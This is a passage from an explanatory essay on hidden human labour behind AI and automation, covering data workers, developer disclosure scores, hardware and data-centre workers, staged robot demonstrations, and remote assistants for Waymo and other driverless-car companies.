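Rahman and Sultana found that some workers, like clients and contractors, remove information, in their case by disguising who and where they are. The researchers spent eight months across 2024 and 2025 at training centres and other sites in Dhaka and Jashore, Bangladesh, and watched about 60 hours of classes. One man worked through a friend's computer in the United States, using the friend's phone number and bank details, and earned far more than he could with a Bangladeshi profile. Another said that clients would offer someone in a poor country $10 for a $50 job. He had opened his own account with his older brother's identity card because he was under 18.

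Neither the client who hires the "American" freelancer nor the platform knows who is doing the work. The worker hides who he is mainly because clients pay less when they know where he lives. Workers also conceal their use of software. One transcriber uploaded recordings privately to YouTube, downloaded the automatic captions and corrected them, which cut a job of two or three hours to less than 30 minutes. Her client may have believed that a person had typed every word, the opposite of the mistake made by Nate's investors, who believed that software was doing work that people did.

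Most of these workers would like more recognition. Many Bangladeshis regard platform work as a prestigious technical job, although some families don't consider it a real job. One worker, Abdullah, left a clothing shop to train in Dhaka and now does annotation and design from a rented desk. He still works part-time at a fuel station for about $90 a month. Pidoux and colleagues likewise found that the union's members objected to their conditions and lack of status, not to the work itself.

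### What AI developers disclose

A developer that doesn't know its workers' names can still publish what it asked them to do and what it requires contractors to pay. The best measure of whether developers do this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator met.

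Three indicators concern data that people made for the model:

- the five largest sources of this data
- the instructions that the developer gave for producing it
- how the workers were paid, where they were, and what labour protections they had.

These three belong to a group of 12 on how the developer acquired its data, which also covers web pages, licensed material, users' conversations and synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated. The paper reports scores for the whole group:

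| Developer | Indicators met, out of 12 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 92% |
| Writer | 7 | 58% |
| Google, Meta | 4 each | 33% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 25% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 17% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0% |

OpenAI can therefore have met at most one of the three data-labour indicators, and xAI met none. IBM met all three. AI21 Labs must have done so too, because it missed only one indicator and that must have been the sources of licensed data, which only IBM disclosed. But even a full score doesn't mean that the public can look up workers' wages, because a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. In the 2024 edition, several companies gained points on labour by clarifying that they had used no human labour to create training data.

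Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure is largely a company's choice. Their evidence is good, because IBM met every indicator, which it could hardly have done if the technology made disclosure impossible. However, IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than some other developers, because it isn't competing to have the most capable model. Google justified withholding details of its training data partly by the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples where a developer will collect them. That risk is a reason not to name a source, but it has little bearing on whether to disclose what labellers earn. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

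The three companies with the highest overall scores all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model asks where the data came from because it takes on some of the model's risks. Consumers have less use for this information and seldom ask for it. This fits the finished-product norm, though Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored poorly.

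Overall disclosure fell in 2025, when the average score dropped to about 41 after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The fall is partly due to changes in the index, as Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and added new companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives wages as an example of what the original index covered, whereas pay now shares an indicator with location and protections. But companies also cooperated less. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30 per cent of the companies the project contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent. Of nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse. Meta stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data, a change unrelated to the new scoring. IBM and Writer improved,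 but the decline includes the best-known developers.

Research papers and system cards (the documents that developers publish with new models) give a similar impression. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, explains how the company chose about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and thanks them by name. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions "human trainers" only in a list of data sources. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from the same year, has a short passage about crowd workers and commits the company to using platforms that pay fairly, but doesn't give pay rates or the number of workers. Three documents cannot establish a trend, and it is easier to thank 40 people by name than several thousand whose names a contractor has removed.

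The EU's AI Act may increase disclosure. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. But a developer could describe its data fully in such a summary without revealing the pay of the people who produced it.

### Whether AI will go on needing this labour

Arets's *The myth of automation* quotes Casilli as saying that data work "will remain necessary as long as we continue to develop AI", because developers have to keep training their systems, adapting them to new customers and checking them for errors. Casilli puts the workforce at roughly 150 million and growing, citing estimates by the World Bank and Oxford researchers. That number is probably much too high for data work alone, because the World Bank's 2023 estimate of 154 to 435 million covers online gig workers of every kind, including programmers and designers.

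Arets goes further in the article's subtitle, claiming that AI will remain dependent on cheap human labour. AI could need some human judgement for decades without needing a large, badly paid workforce to supply it, so the two claims require different evidence.

Models already do much of the work that rankers used to do. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. Those judgements replaced human rankings for harmlessness, though people still ranked answers for helpfulness. For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without rankings. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer or runs the code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this method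 for its January 2025 model, R1, but human annotators still tidied some of the model's training examples.

These methods can produce far more judgements from each hour of human work. Suppose a worker ranks 20 pairs of answers in an hour. An expert might spend the same hour writing one hard problem and a marking scheme that a model can use to grade 10,000 attempts. The developer may still pay for more expert hours in total if it wants problems in every branch of medicine, law and engineering.

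Some suppliers' figures suggest this has happened. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits experts to train models, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. If both figures are accurate, these experts work roughly 18,000 hours a day through Mercor alone, for about 77 times the hourly pay the ILO found in Kenya. A month earlier, Business Insider reported that xAI was laying off about 500 general annotators while planning a large increase in specialist tutors.

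Casilli doubts that a real shift towards experts has happened. He told the Pulitzer Center that his team had met data workers with doctorates for more than ten years, often doing simple image labelling. The ILO's figures on education support him, as does Joan Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 platforms and says that a worker with a PhD who does annotation gets "paid like everybody else". Mercor's rates don't contradict this experience, but they show that part of the industry now pays for expertise rather than only advertising it. General work seems to be declining. One of Rahman and Sultana's participants said that clients were turning to automated tools instead of hiring people, and Mechanical Turk has closed.

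It is harder to say how much human work a leading model used in 2026, because developers don't publish the hours people worked. Only IBM and Writer told the index what their models had cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million for data processing, but did not say how much of that went to people. Neither model is at the frontier, so their costs can't be used as estimates of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

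Casilli was therefore right that developers were still buying a great deal of human data work in late 2025. His forecast of lasting dependence on this work is less certain. Models can already do part of the checking and adapting he cites as reasons for it, and they have been improving quickly. People will probably still have to decide what a model should value, but a small staff could write the principles, and users' reactions could supply much of the rest.

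Kinyua, now president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the Pulitzer Center that its members fear "being discarded while the system we sustain grows wealthier", rather than becoming obsolete. They could be discarded in this way even if Casilli's forecast is wrong, because a company can keep selling what it built from their labour after it stops hiring them.

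## Hardware work: the people who make and repair the machines

Hardware work means making, assembling, repairing and tending the physical machines that AI runs on or controls. While a labeller's judgements end up as slight changes to the numbers inside a model, the people who build its computers produce a physical server with a serial number and, usually, a label that names a country. A chatbot's user never sees that label because the server sits in a guarded building, perhaps on another continent. Users therefore don't see hardware work, whatever a company says about it. Companies haven't always kept quiet about this work, and some featured their factory workers in press kits and brochures long before anyone sold a chatbot.

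### Memory threaded by hand

From the mid-1950s until the 1970s, most computers held their data in core memory, a grid of tiny magnetic rings strung on wires. The direction of each ring's magnetism represented a 0 or a 1. According to the Computer History Museum's *Magnetic Core Memory*, manufacturers gave the stringing mostly to women, who used microscopes to pass the wires through holes about as wide as a pencil lead. RF Cafe's *Computer Core Memories Handmade* (1972) describes memories with as many as ten million rings, and reports that expensive attempts at automation had not matched hand wiring for speed, economy and reliability. Machines did take over some of the threading, and a University of Amsterdam account mentions a mechanised process that cut the time for 4,096 rings from 25 hours to 12 minutes.

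The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft stored its programs in rope memory. The computer read a 1 where a wire passed through a ring and a 0 where it went around. Women at the defence company Raytheon, near Boston, threaded the wires with a needle while a machine showed them which ring came next. They were putting the software into the computer by hand, so a mistake would have changed the program. Mary Lou Rogers, who worked on Apollo, recalls in Science News' *Core memory weavers and Navajo women made the Apollo missions possible* that three or four people had to look at each component before it passed.

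In *Making Core Memory*, Shorey and Rosner (2019) asked engineers from early computer firms about this kind of work. The engineers often called it "assembly", and Frederick Dill said he had never heard stringing cores described as a weaving problem. Raytheon's press kit, by contrast, called the women "space age needleworkers". "Assembly" left the women out, and Raytheon's phrase included them but made precise electronic work sound like embroidery. Neither wording required a plan to conceal anything, since Dill was thinking about components and a press officer presumably wanted a picture that newspapers would print.

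Apollo's engineers called the process the "LOL" method, short for "Little Old Ladies". A 1975 NASA report on the missions called the computer's performance "flawless" and praised its software but, as Science News points out, did not mention the women who had wired that software into place. This omission is easier to excuse than the nickname. Summaries of this kind seldom mention assembly workers, so it probably owes more to the norm of presenting a finished product than to any view of these women in particular.

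### The rug and the circuit at Shiprock

Fairchild Semiconductor, a founding company of Silicon Valley, opened a plant in 1965 at Shiprock, New Mexico, on the Navajo reservation. The workers, most of them Navajo women, assembled integrated circuits under microscopes. *Indigenous Circuits* (Nakamura, 2014) reports that the plant employed 922 Navajos in 1974 and that about 5 per cent of its output failed, a far lower rate than at other plants.

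Fairchild was proud of these workers and advertised them. Its 1969 brochure for the dedication of a new building opens with a photograph of a rug in a geometric pattern, followed by a Navajo woman at her loom and then a Navajo woman at a microscope, with a white man looking over her shoulder. Next is an enlarged circuit of a type used in communications satellites, whose right angles closely resemble the rug's. The text credits the plant's success partly to "innate Navajo skill". Business Week took up the same idea, saying that years of rug weaving had taught the workers to visualise complicated patterns and so to memorise circuit designs.

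Fairchild had more ordinary reasons for choosing Shiprock. The Navajo lent the company $700,000 towards the building, and the federal government supplied free equipment and money for training. Wages were very low, there were no unions, and the women had hardly any other paid work available. Nakamura argues that Fairchild discovered the women's special talents only after it had learned of these advantages. Its brochure discusses quality, not cost. Fairchild also had to please the tribe, which owned the plant and whose chairman, Raymond Nakai, wanted the Navajo to become what he called an "Industrial Nation". Presenting factory work as a continuation of Navajo tradition suited both him and Fairchild.

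The low failure rate suggests that the women were very good at the job, but the brochure plays down how they became good at it. Jim Tutt, a Navajo engineer at the plant, remembered the work as tedious and said that some recruits couldn't handle so many hours at a microscope. Those who stayed had learned a demanding trade, and an employer who describes such skill as a racial gift has less reason to pay for it as expertise. By the definition of obscured labour, a company can therefore show a worker's face in its publicity and still obscure part of her work. Fairchild's publicity also leaves out the women's own accounts.

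The publicity did not keep the Shiprock workers in the history of computing either. Fairchild closed the plant in 1975 after members of the American Indian Movement, a civil rights group, occupied it to protest against layoffs. The company blamed the unstable labour situation, but many people suspected that it wanted the even lower wages in Asia. Years later, when former Fairchild executive Charlie Sporck described the company's search for cheap labour, his interviewer had to remind him of Shiprock. "It never worked out, though," Sporck said. Even Nakamura, who specialises in race and digital media, had never heard of the plant until she opened a box of old Fairchild newsletters and annual reports, she recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Indigenous Circuits*.

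### A face on a new iPhone

In August 2008, Mark Mitchell, an IT manager in Hull, England, switched on his new iPhone and found photographs on it of a young woman in a striped factory uniform, smiling and making a peace sign beside a production line. He posted them on the MacRumors forum on 20 August, and within days newspapers in Europe and China were writing about "iPhone Girl".

She worked for Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembled the phones in Shenzhen. Its spokesman said that workers usually took photographs with every phone to test the camera, and that this time somebody had forgotten to delete them. When readers worried that she had lost her job, a Foxconn representative said she was "definitely not fired" (MacRumors, 2008). The South China Morning Post's *Frenzy scares iPhone Girl* described her as shocked by her fame and afraid of the media.

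If Foxconn's explanation is right, other buyers' phones had held similar pictures until a worker deleted them. A tester deletes her pictures for much the same reason that she wipes off her fingerprints, because a customer who found either might think the phone was second-hand. Mitchell did think so, and was "a little angry" until he looked at the pictures properly. Nobody at the factory need have thought of deleting them as hiding labour. The case resembles Marx's example of the blunt knife that reminds its user of the cutler, since the worker was revealed only because of a small fault in the finishing.

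In *iPhone 3G*, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected what people wrote about the photographs. One forum member said he would have returned the phone because he wanted to be the first to play with it. Another replied that somebody had almost certainly handled his own phone before he did. Several people said they would have been delighted to find such a picture, and one proposed that Apple let buyers choose whether to see the workers. These comments fit the experiments in which customers liked to see effort, though writing a friendly comment takes little effort.

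Cook and colleagues think that her smile surprised people because press coverage of Apple at the time was full of reports of suicides at its Chinese suppliers. They seem to have confused two events, since the deaths that made Foxconn notorious came mostly in 2010. But some commenters did already expect a sweatshop, and one was relieved that the factory didn't look like what he had imagined. Many others wrote mainly about how pretty she was, so an interest in labour explains only part of the attention. A photograph of a tired middle-aged man might not have spread beyond the forum.

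### The people who assemble AI servers

Foxconn has since become a major builder of AI servers. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company hopes to make half of the world's supply and that its manufacturing capacity is fully booked through 2028. Its plant near Guadalajara, Mexico, costing about $900 million, was to become the world's largest for servers that use Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The public is unlikely to find a worker's photograph on one of these servers, because cloud companies buy them and people use them remotely.

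Most of what outsiders know about these workers comes from journalists and campaign groups. For *Workers describe abusive treatment in Taiwan's semiconductor factories*, Liu and Beltran (2025) interviewed more than ten recent arrivals from the Philippines, who described overnight shifts of up to 16 hours, verbal abuse and threats of deportation. One woman started 12-hour night shifts two days after she landed, processing chip components for customers that included Nvidia. She said colleagues bullied her for months and she had to resign after she complained. One man tested servers worth millions of dollars for Elon Musk's company xAI. ASE Technology, one of the employers that workers complained about, said it investigates reports of bullying, and the server maker Super Micro said it obeys labour law. So few interviews can't establish how common such treatment is, but Rest of World's *Taiwan's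 chip plants run on migrant workers. Job brokers run their lives* (2025) found that Filipinos now staff some production lines almost entirely.

The connection between a factory and an AI company can be hard to find, even with the company's help. For *The Price of Work*, Transparentem interviewed 22 Vietnamese workers at four suppliers in Taiwan and found that most had borrowed money to pay high recruitment fees, which put them at risk of debt bondage. Transparentem then spent months writing to companies that might be buying from these suppliers. Amazon reopened the matter in January 2025 after Transparentem described some photographs to it. In February it confirmed that Accton, which had bought from one of the suppliers, Gianta, provided "support" to Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs its AI chips. An outsider can't tell from the delay alone whether Amazon was slow to look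 or its staff did not know about a supplier two companies away.

Some chip workers do have bargaining power because a stopped production line is expensive, whereas a freelancer on a labelling platform who stops work for a day loses her place to the next person in the chat group. In October 2026 roughly a dozen employees of the American memory maker Micron held a one-day strike in Taiwan, the first in the island's chip industry. Wilkins (2026), in *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars?*, connects the strike to a rise in Micron's annual profit from $8.5 billion to nearly $85 billion. One union agreed terms with the company, but the members of another, which represents some 2,300 workers, voted overwhelmingly to reject them.

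### Building sites with secret clients

People also build the data centres that house the servers. Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has its flagship site in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's finance chief said that "no one in the history of man built data centers this fast". *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) examines what that speed meant for the builders. Federal safety records from 2025 describe three workers with broken legs: an excavator pinned one, glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds fell on another, and a third fell from a ladder. Between them, two electricians complained of 60-hour weeks and managers who called cold drinking water a luxury. Both would speak only anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

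Oracle responded on the day the article appeared. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, Souders (2026) writes for the company that its rate of recordable incidents is about 2.5 times lower than the industry's, and that it received no reports of anyone discouraging workers from drinking. Oracle declined Chow's request for the data behind the rate. Employers also record such injuries themselves, so neither side's account settles how safe the site is. Oracle openly advertises the site's workforce of up to 9,000 people and their nearly 20 million hours of work, which is more than a full-time year for each person. As at Shiprock, the company describes the workforce in terms that flatter the project, while the electricians' contracts limit what they can add.

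European sites can be even more closed. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) describes the case of a 34-year-old Romanian it calls Sandu Dumitrescu, who tested electrical equipment at a Google data centre in Belgium. In March 2026, at the end of a shift of almost ten hours, he agreed to run two more tests and connected cables he believed were dead. They were live, and the blast burned 12 per cent of his body. He had a week-by-week contract through a Dutch recruitment agency, and the main electrical subcontractor was Irish. Belgium's labour inspectorate found no wrongdoing, though he says it never interviewed him. The recruitment agency disputes the journalists' account, and Google says its contracts require suppliers to provide safe conditions.

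McNamara and Daalder found that construction firms often have to keep the names of their technology clients secret, and that unions in seven countries had trouble getting into some sites. This secrecy is deliberate, since somebody has to write it into a contract. But managers told Chow that they need NDAs to protect trade secrets in a competitive field, and a rival could learn a lot from the size and power supply of a new data centre. Hiding the electricians who work on a data centre would not make a chatbot seem more intelligent. So a company can hide workers on purpose without doing it to make a product look autonomous. Whatever the motive, the secrecy makes it just as hard for workers to talk about their injuries.

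### A year in a robotics laboratory

Robots are different, because their makers do want them to look as if they work alone. The Just Tech essay *Behind the Curtain* describes a year of fieldwork in a robotics laboratory, and the paper behind it, *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (Xu and Hauser, 2024), gives more detail. The laboratory, at an American university, had about 25 engineers, mostly graduate students. The fieldwork followed two projects over 45 visits: a humanoid robot given the pseudonym Dra, and a chair-shaped robot for moving hospital patients. Because the paper is from 2024, Dra's clumsiness is weak evidence of what robots can do now.

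For months the robot Dra failed to take the cap off a bottle. Late one night it succeeded, with a jittery movement. The leader of the other project shouted, "This is the future!" and everyone cheered. In the essay, this success becomes "one short second" of a demonstration video. In the paper's field note it is "one scene", labelled "Dra teleoperation", which means that a person was controlling the robot from a distance. The people in the room knew this and were celebrating what the robot's body could now do. A stranger who saw only the clip might think the robot had decided how to grip the cap.

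Xu and Hauser describe another of the team's videos in more detail. Dra, alone in the picture, puts a pot on a burner, adds noodles and seasoning, stirs, and hands the meal to a member of the team. Before filming, the engineers had opened the noodle packet and replaced the fiddly seasoning sachet with a plastic bottle. They poured the water themselves because a spill could have damaged the robot. They kept the cables, the safety tether and the operator, who wore a virtual-reality headset, out of the frame. The footage therefore implied that the robot was autonomous, but viewers who understood the term could tell that it wasn't from the video's title, which described it as a "VR teleoperation demo". A caption showed that the video ran at two to four times normal speed.

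The essay's two public demonstrations seem to have come with less explanation. At a technology conference, a speaker asked his humanoid to "give me a hug", and it embraced him while an operator with a headset and a remote control stood out of the audience's sight. At a robot race, one team's humanoid crossed the finishing line with the help of four engineers. Two steered it by keyboard and remote control, and two held up a frame to catch it if it fell. The camera operator stayed close to the team but filmed only the robot. The essay treats both events as performances of autonomy. That is clearly right about the hug, but spectators at the race could presumably see the four engineers around the robot, so the performance would have misled mainly those who watched the film.

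Repairs stayed out of public view without any staging, because the engineers considered them too ordinary to mention to outsiders. "It's not that impressive at all," one said. In the second week of fieldwork Dra was broken, and a senior engineer estimated that fixing it would take at least ten hours of uninterrupted work. Repairs often took from several days to two weeks, and even experienced people made mistakes that forced them to take everything apart again. One engineer remembered spending about two hours trying and failing to remove a single stripped screw. When a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system, two colleagues laughed and said there were "thirty possibilities".

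The fieldwork found two reasons why work went unseen. The engineers kept some of it out of view for the show, and they left out the rest because they did not think it worth mentioning. The team could not reasonably have fitted a two-week repair into a video of a few minutes. But they could have shown the operator by moving the camera, so leaving him out was a choice about what viewers would believe.

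The engineers didn't necessarily hide themselves for cynical reasons. Xu and Hauser compare them to nurses who groom a patient before the family visits. They saw people stepping back so that a robot they had looked after for months could look its best, but they warn that this care doesn't excuse the field or rule out harsher interpretations. The essay, two years later, calls the result a "masquerade". Both descriptions can be true, because affection for the robot explains why the engineers hid themselves, but their hiding can still give viewers a false idea of the robot.

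### How hardware work differs from data work

The engineers lose less by being invisible than labellers do. When the robot they built looks capable, their laboratory gets the credit. They can put their names on research papers and expect a good career, though according to the essay, junior staff do much of the thankless work and get the least recognition. A labeller gets no such benefit when a chatbot looks clever. The Shenzhen phone tester and the Abilene electricians are in much the same position as the labeller, so hardware work is also divided between workers with status and workers without it.

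Hardware workers are easier to trace in one respect, because the goods they make have to cross borders. American law generally requires imported goods to show their country of origin, and it bans imports made with forced labour. In September 2025, according to Evidensia, US customs issued an order against the Taiwanese bicycle maker Giant, citing debt bondage, withheld wages and other signs of forced labour. The following February, Taiwan's Ministry of Labor published guidelines to help businesses prevent forced labour, which JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026) describes as a response to American trade enforcement. Critics say the guidelines do not address systemic problems such as debt bondage. Still, an order about bicycles had some effect in a country that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Data labels sent from Nairobi to California over the internet carry no country-of-origin mark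 and do not pass through customs.

Large buyers also expect factories to undergo audits. *Foxconn expands RBA audits as AI server demand drives global factory growth* (Tu, 2026) reports that Foxconn had completed 85 audits at 65 sites by the end of 2025 under the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group. The number of audits doesn't show what the auditors found, and Electronics Watch's *Seeds of change for migrant workers in Taiwan's semiconductor plants* (2026) describes how hard it is to monitor these factories independently. Someone typing a question into a chatbot sees none of this and can't tell from the screen which company built the server.

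Most hardware work, like most data work, is past labour. The chip, the server and the building are finished before the customer asks anything. A technician who replaces a failed server while people are using a chatbot does live labour, but doesn't write any of the replies. Saying that the chatbot "works by itself" is about as true as saying it of a lift that needs regular maintenance. The operator behind the hug was also working live, but supplied the movement for which the audience was applauding the robot.

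## Remote helpers of driverless cars and robots

The hidden operator who made a laboratory robot hug its presenter was teleoperating it, which means controlling its movement directly from a distance. A remote assistant only gives advice, and the machine controls its own movement. If a parked lorry blocks a driverless taxi, a teleoperator steers the taxi around it, whereas a remote assistant suggests a path and the taxi's software steers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the remote assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Teleoperation and remote assistance are both live labour. A teleoperator in a "driverless" taxi service would clearly be standing in for the software, but it is less clear whether someone who only advises the software is doing so.

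### One request for help

Waymo, the robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, explained its system in a 2024 blog post, *Fleet response*, and added details in a February 2026 letter to a US senator. Suppose a taxi comes to a construction site where the traffic cones are arranged in an odd pattern.

1. The car's software can't tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to one of Waymo's assistance centres. It goes on controlling the car in the meantime.
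2. The question goes to an available agent with training in that kind of request.
3. She sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which she can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected.
4. She answers that the cones close the left lane. In harder cases she can ask for a particular lane or propose a path.
5. The software compares her suggestion with what the sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. If a cyclist is about to cross the path she proposed, the car waits.
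6. She returns to a pool of agents, and her next question may come from a different car.

An agent answers in "a matter of seconds", and Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before the agent replies. If the car still can't continue, Waymo may have to send someone to fetch it.

The software can reject advice, but it does not always reject wrong advice. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and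 there was no crash.

Software can check a proposed path for obstacles more easily than it can check the answer to a question it sent because its own sensor data was inconclusive. In Austin, the software controlled the wheels throughout, but the agent in effect decided that the car should go.

### What "autonomous" can truthfully mean

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks such agents are drivers in a real sense. Waymo had called an agent's answer "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades. He argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving.

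California's definitions leave room for this argument. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives information or advice, from a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time. But the draft also counts recognising and classifying objects as part of driving, so the agent who misclassified the school bus could fit either definition.

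Engineers use a narrower test of autonomy than most passengers would. Waymo describes its system as "Level 4", meaning that within a limited area it does all the driving and can stop the car safely without human help. A car that stops safely and waits for advice can pass this test, even if the wait delays its passenger.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but the software sometimes sends a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car stays stopped until the agent replies. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Agents took longer to reply, some cars stood still at intersections, and Waymo suspended the service within an hour.

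Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo says that this count includes ordinary traffic delays, and that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. It has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions. The cars were autonomous in the sense that no one steered them remotely, but the service still depended on people answering the cars' questions quickly enough. A company can therefore truthfully call its cars autonomous, even though a passenger would be wrong to take the word to mean that no one else is involved.

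### The Senate hearing and Waymo's letter

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote helpers. At a Senate hearing the next day he questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, who disclosed that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* quotes Peña as saying, "They provide guidance. They do not drive the vehicles." According to Futurism, Peña declined to say how many agents there were.

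Many headlines treated the agents' existence as a revelation, but as The Autopian pointed out, Waymo had never hidden them and had described their work in detail in a May 2024 post. However, the post doesn't give the number of agents or mention the Philippines, and a passenger is more likely to see a bus-stop advertisement with the words "Welcome to the future" than to read it. Waymo had disclosed the work to anyone who looked it up but left it out of what most customers saw, which is a mild form of obscured labour.

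Some of the public had thought that no people were involved, and the disclosure created a new misunderstanding, that people abroad were driving the cars. On 16 February Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the transport secretary to investigate. Carter (2026) wrote that Peña had testified to "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines, and that people abroad might be directly controlling cars on American streets. Peña had said that the workers there did not drive the cars.

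Waymo answered Markey on 17 February and published a summary, *Advice, not control* (2026), the same day. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in two Philippine cities and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The company said it had never used remote driving. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that specially trained American staff have a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. Since Waymo published the number of agents within two weeks of the hearing, it can't have regarded that figure as a vital secret. Peña may simply not have had the number available at the hearing.

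Waymo's senior American agents also handle emergencies. After one of its cars hit a pupil, who reported minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. At the scene of a shooting, a police officer in contact with Waymo's staff switched off the automated system and drove the car into a garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that the episode took less than three minutes. As a public employee, the officer would not be included in any count of Waymo's workforce.

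### What seven companies disclosed and withheld

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March. The report's first finding is that all seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles. The office also released the companies' letters, which show how each one handled the question.

| Company | Where its helpers work | Whether they can move the vehicle | Answer on how often they help |
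|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | It "varies"; operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | The rate keeps changing and figures "could be misleading"; confidential |
| Motional | Nevada | No | No rate and no reason |
| Nuro | United States | No | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Skipped the question; some answers would reveal trade secrets |
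| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Only the 2 mph tool | The raw number is "not material" and a trade secret |
| Zoox | United States | No | No rate and no specific reason |

Some companies play down the work through their choice of words in the letters. Motional writes that it does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", the term in Markey's question, and then describes "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who approve or suggest paths. It also reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. These shares don't show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell.

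Waymo reasonably objected to giving a raw count of its cars' questions, which would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people if the software resolves most questions before anyone answers. Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the car's driving plan. That figure would have avoided the problem, but Waymo withheld it too. May Mobility was right that companies may count help differently, but a regulator can fix this by setting a definition, as California did when it defined a stoppage as lasting at least 120 seconds.

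The competition argument is harder to dismiss, because a rival could learn a lot from how often Waymo's software needs help and in which situations. But a city deciding whether to welcome the cars has good reason to want the same information. Another robotaxi company, Cruise, disclosed such a figure in November 2023, when Kyle Vogt, then its head, said that its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. He did so only after The New York Times had reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and the company was in serious trouble with regulators at the time.

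These companies were asked directly, so their refusals were deliberate, whereas an advertisement may leave out human work from habit. All seven confirmed that people do some of the work, but none would say how much. Even companies whose figures would presumably have compared well refused, so ordinary legal caution, and not just embarrassment about poor figures, is probably part of the reason.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for being the only company with helpers abroad, who hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. The median one-way delay between a car and an agent is 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. This difference is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to read a question and reply, and the report itself says that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The agent who gave the wrong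 answer in the Austin school bus incident was in Michigan, not the Philippines.

Markey asked 14 questions, none of them about the helpers' pay, but the answers about fatigue and training describe some of their working conditions. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo, which hires its overseas agents through vendors, suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. The senator was asking on behalf of passengers and other road users, so an agent in the Philippines may gain little from the inquiry and could lose the job if Congress bans overseas help.

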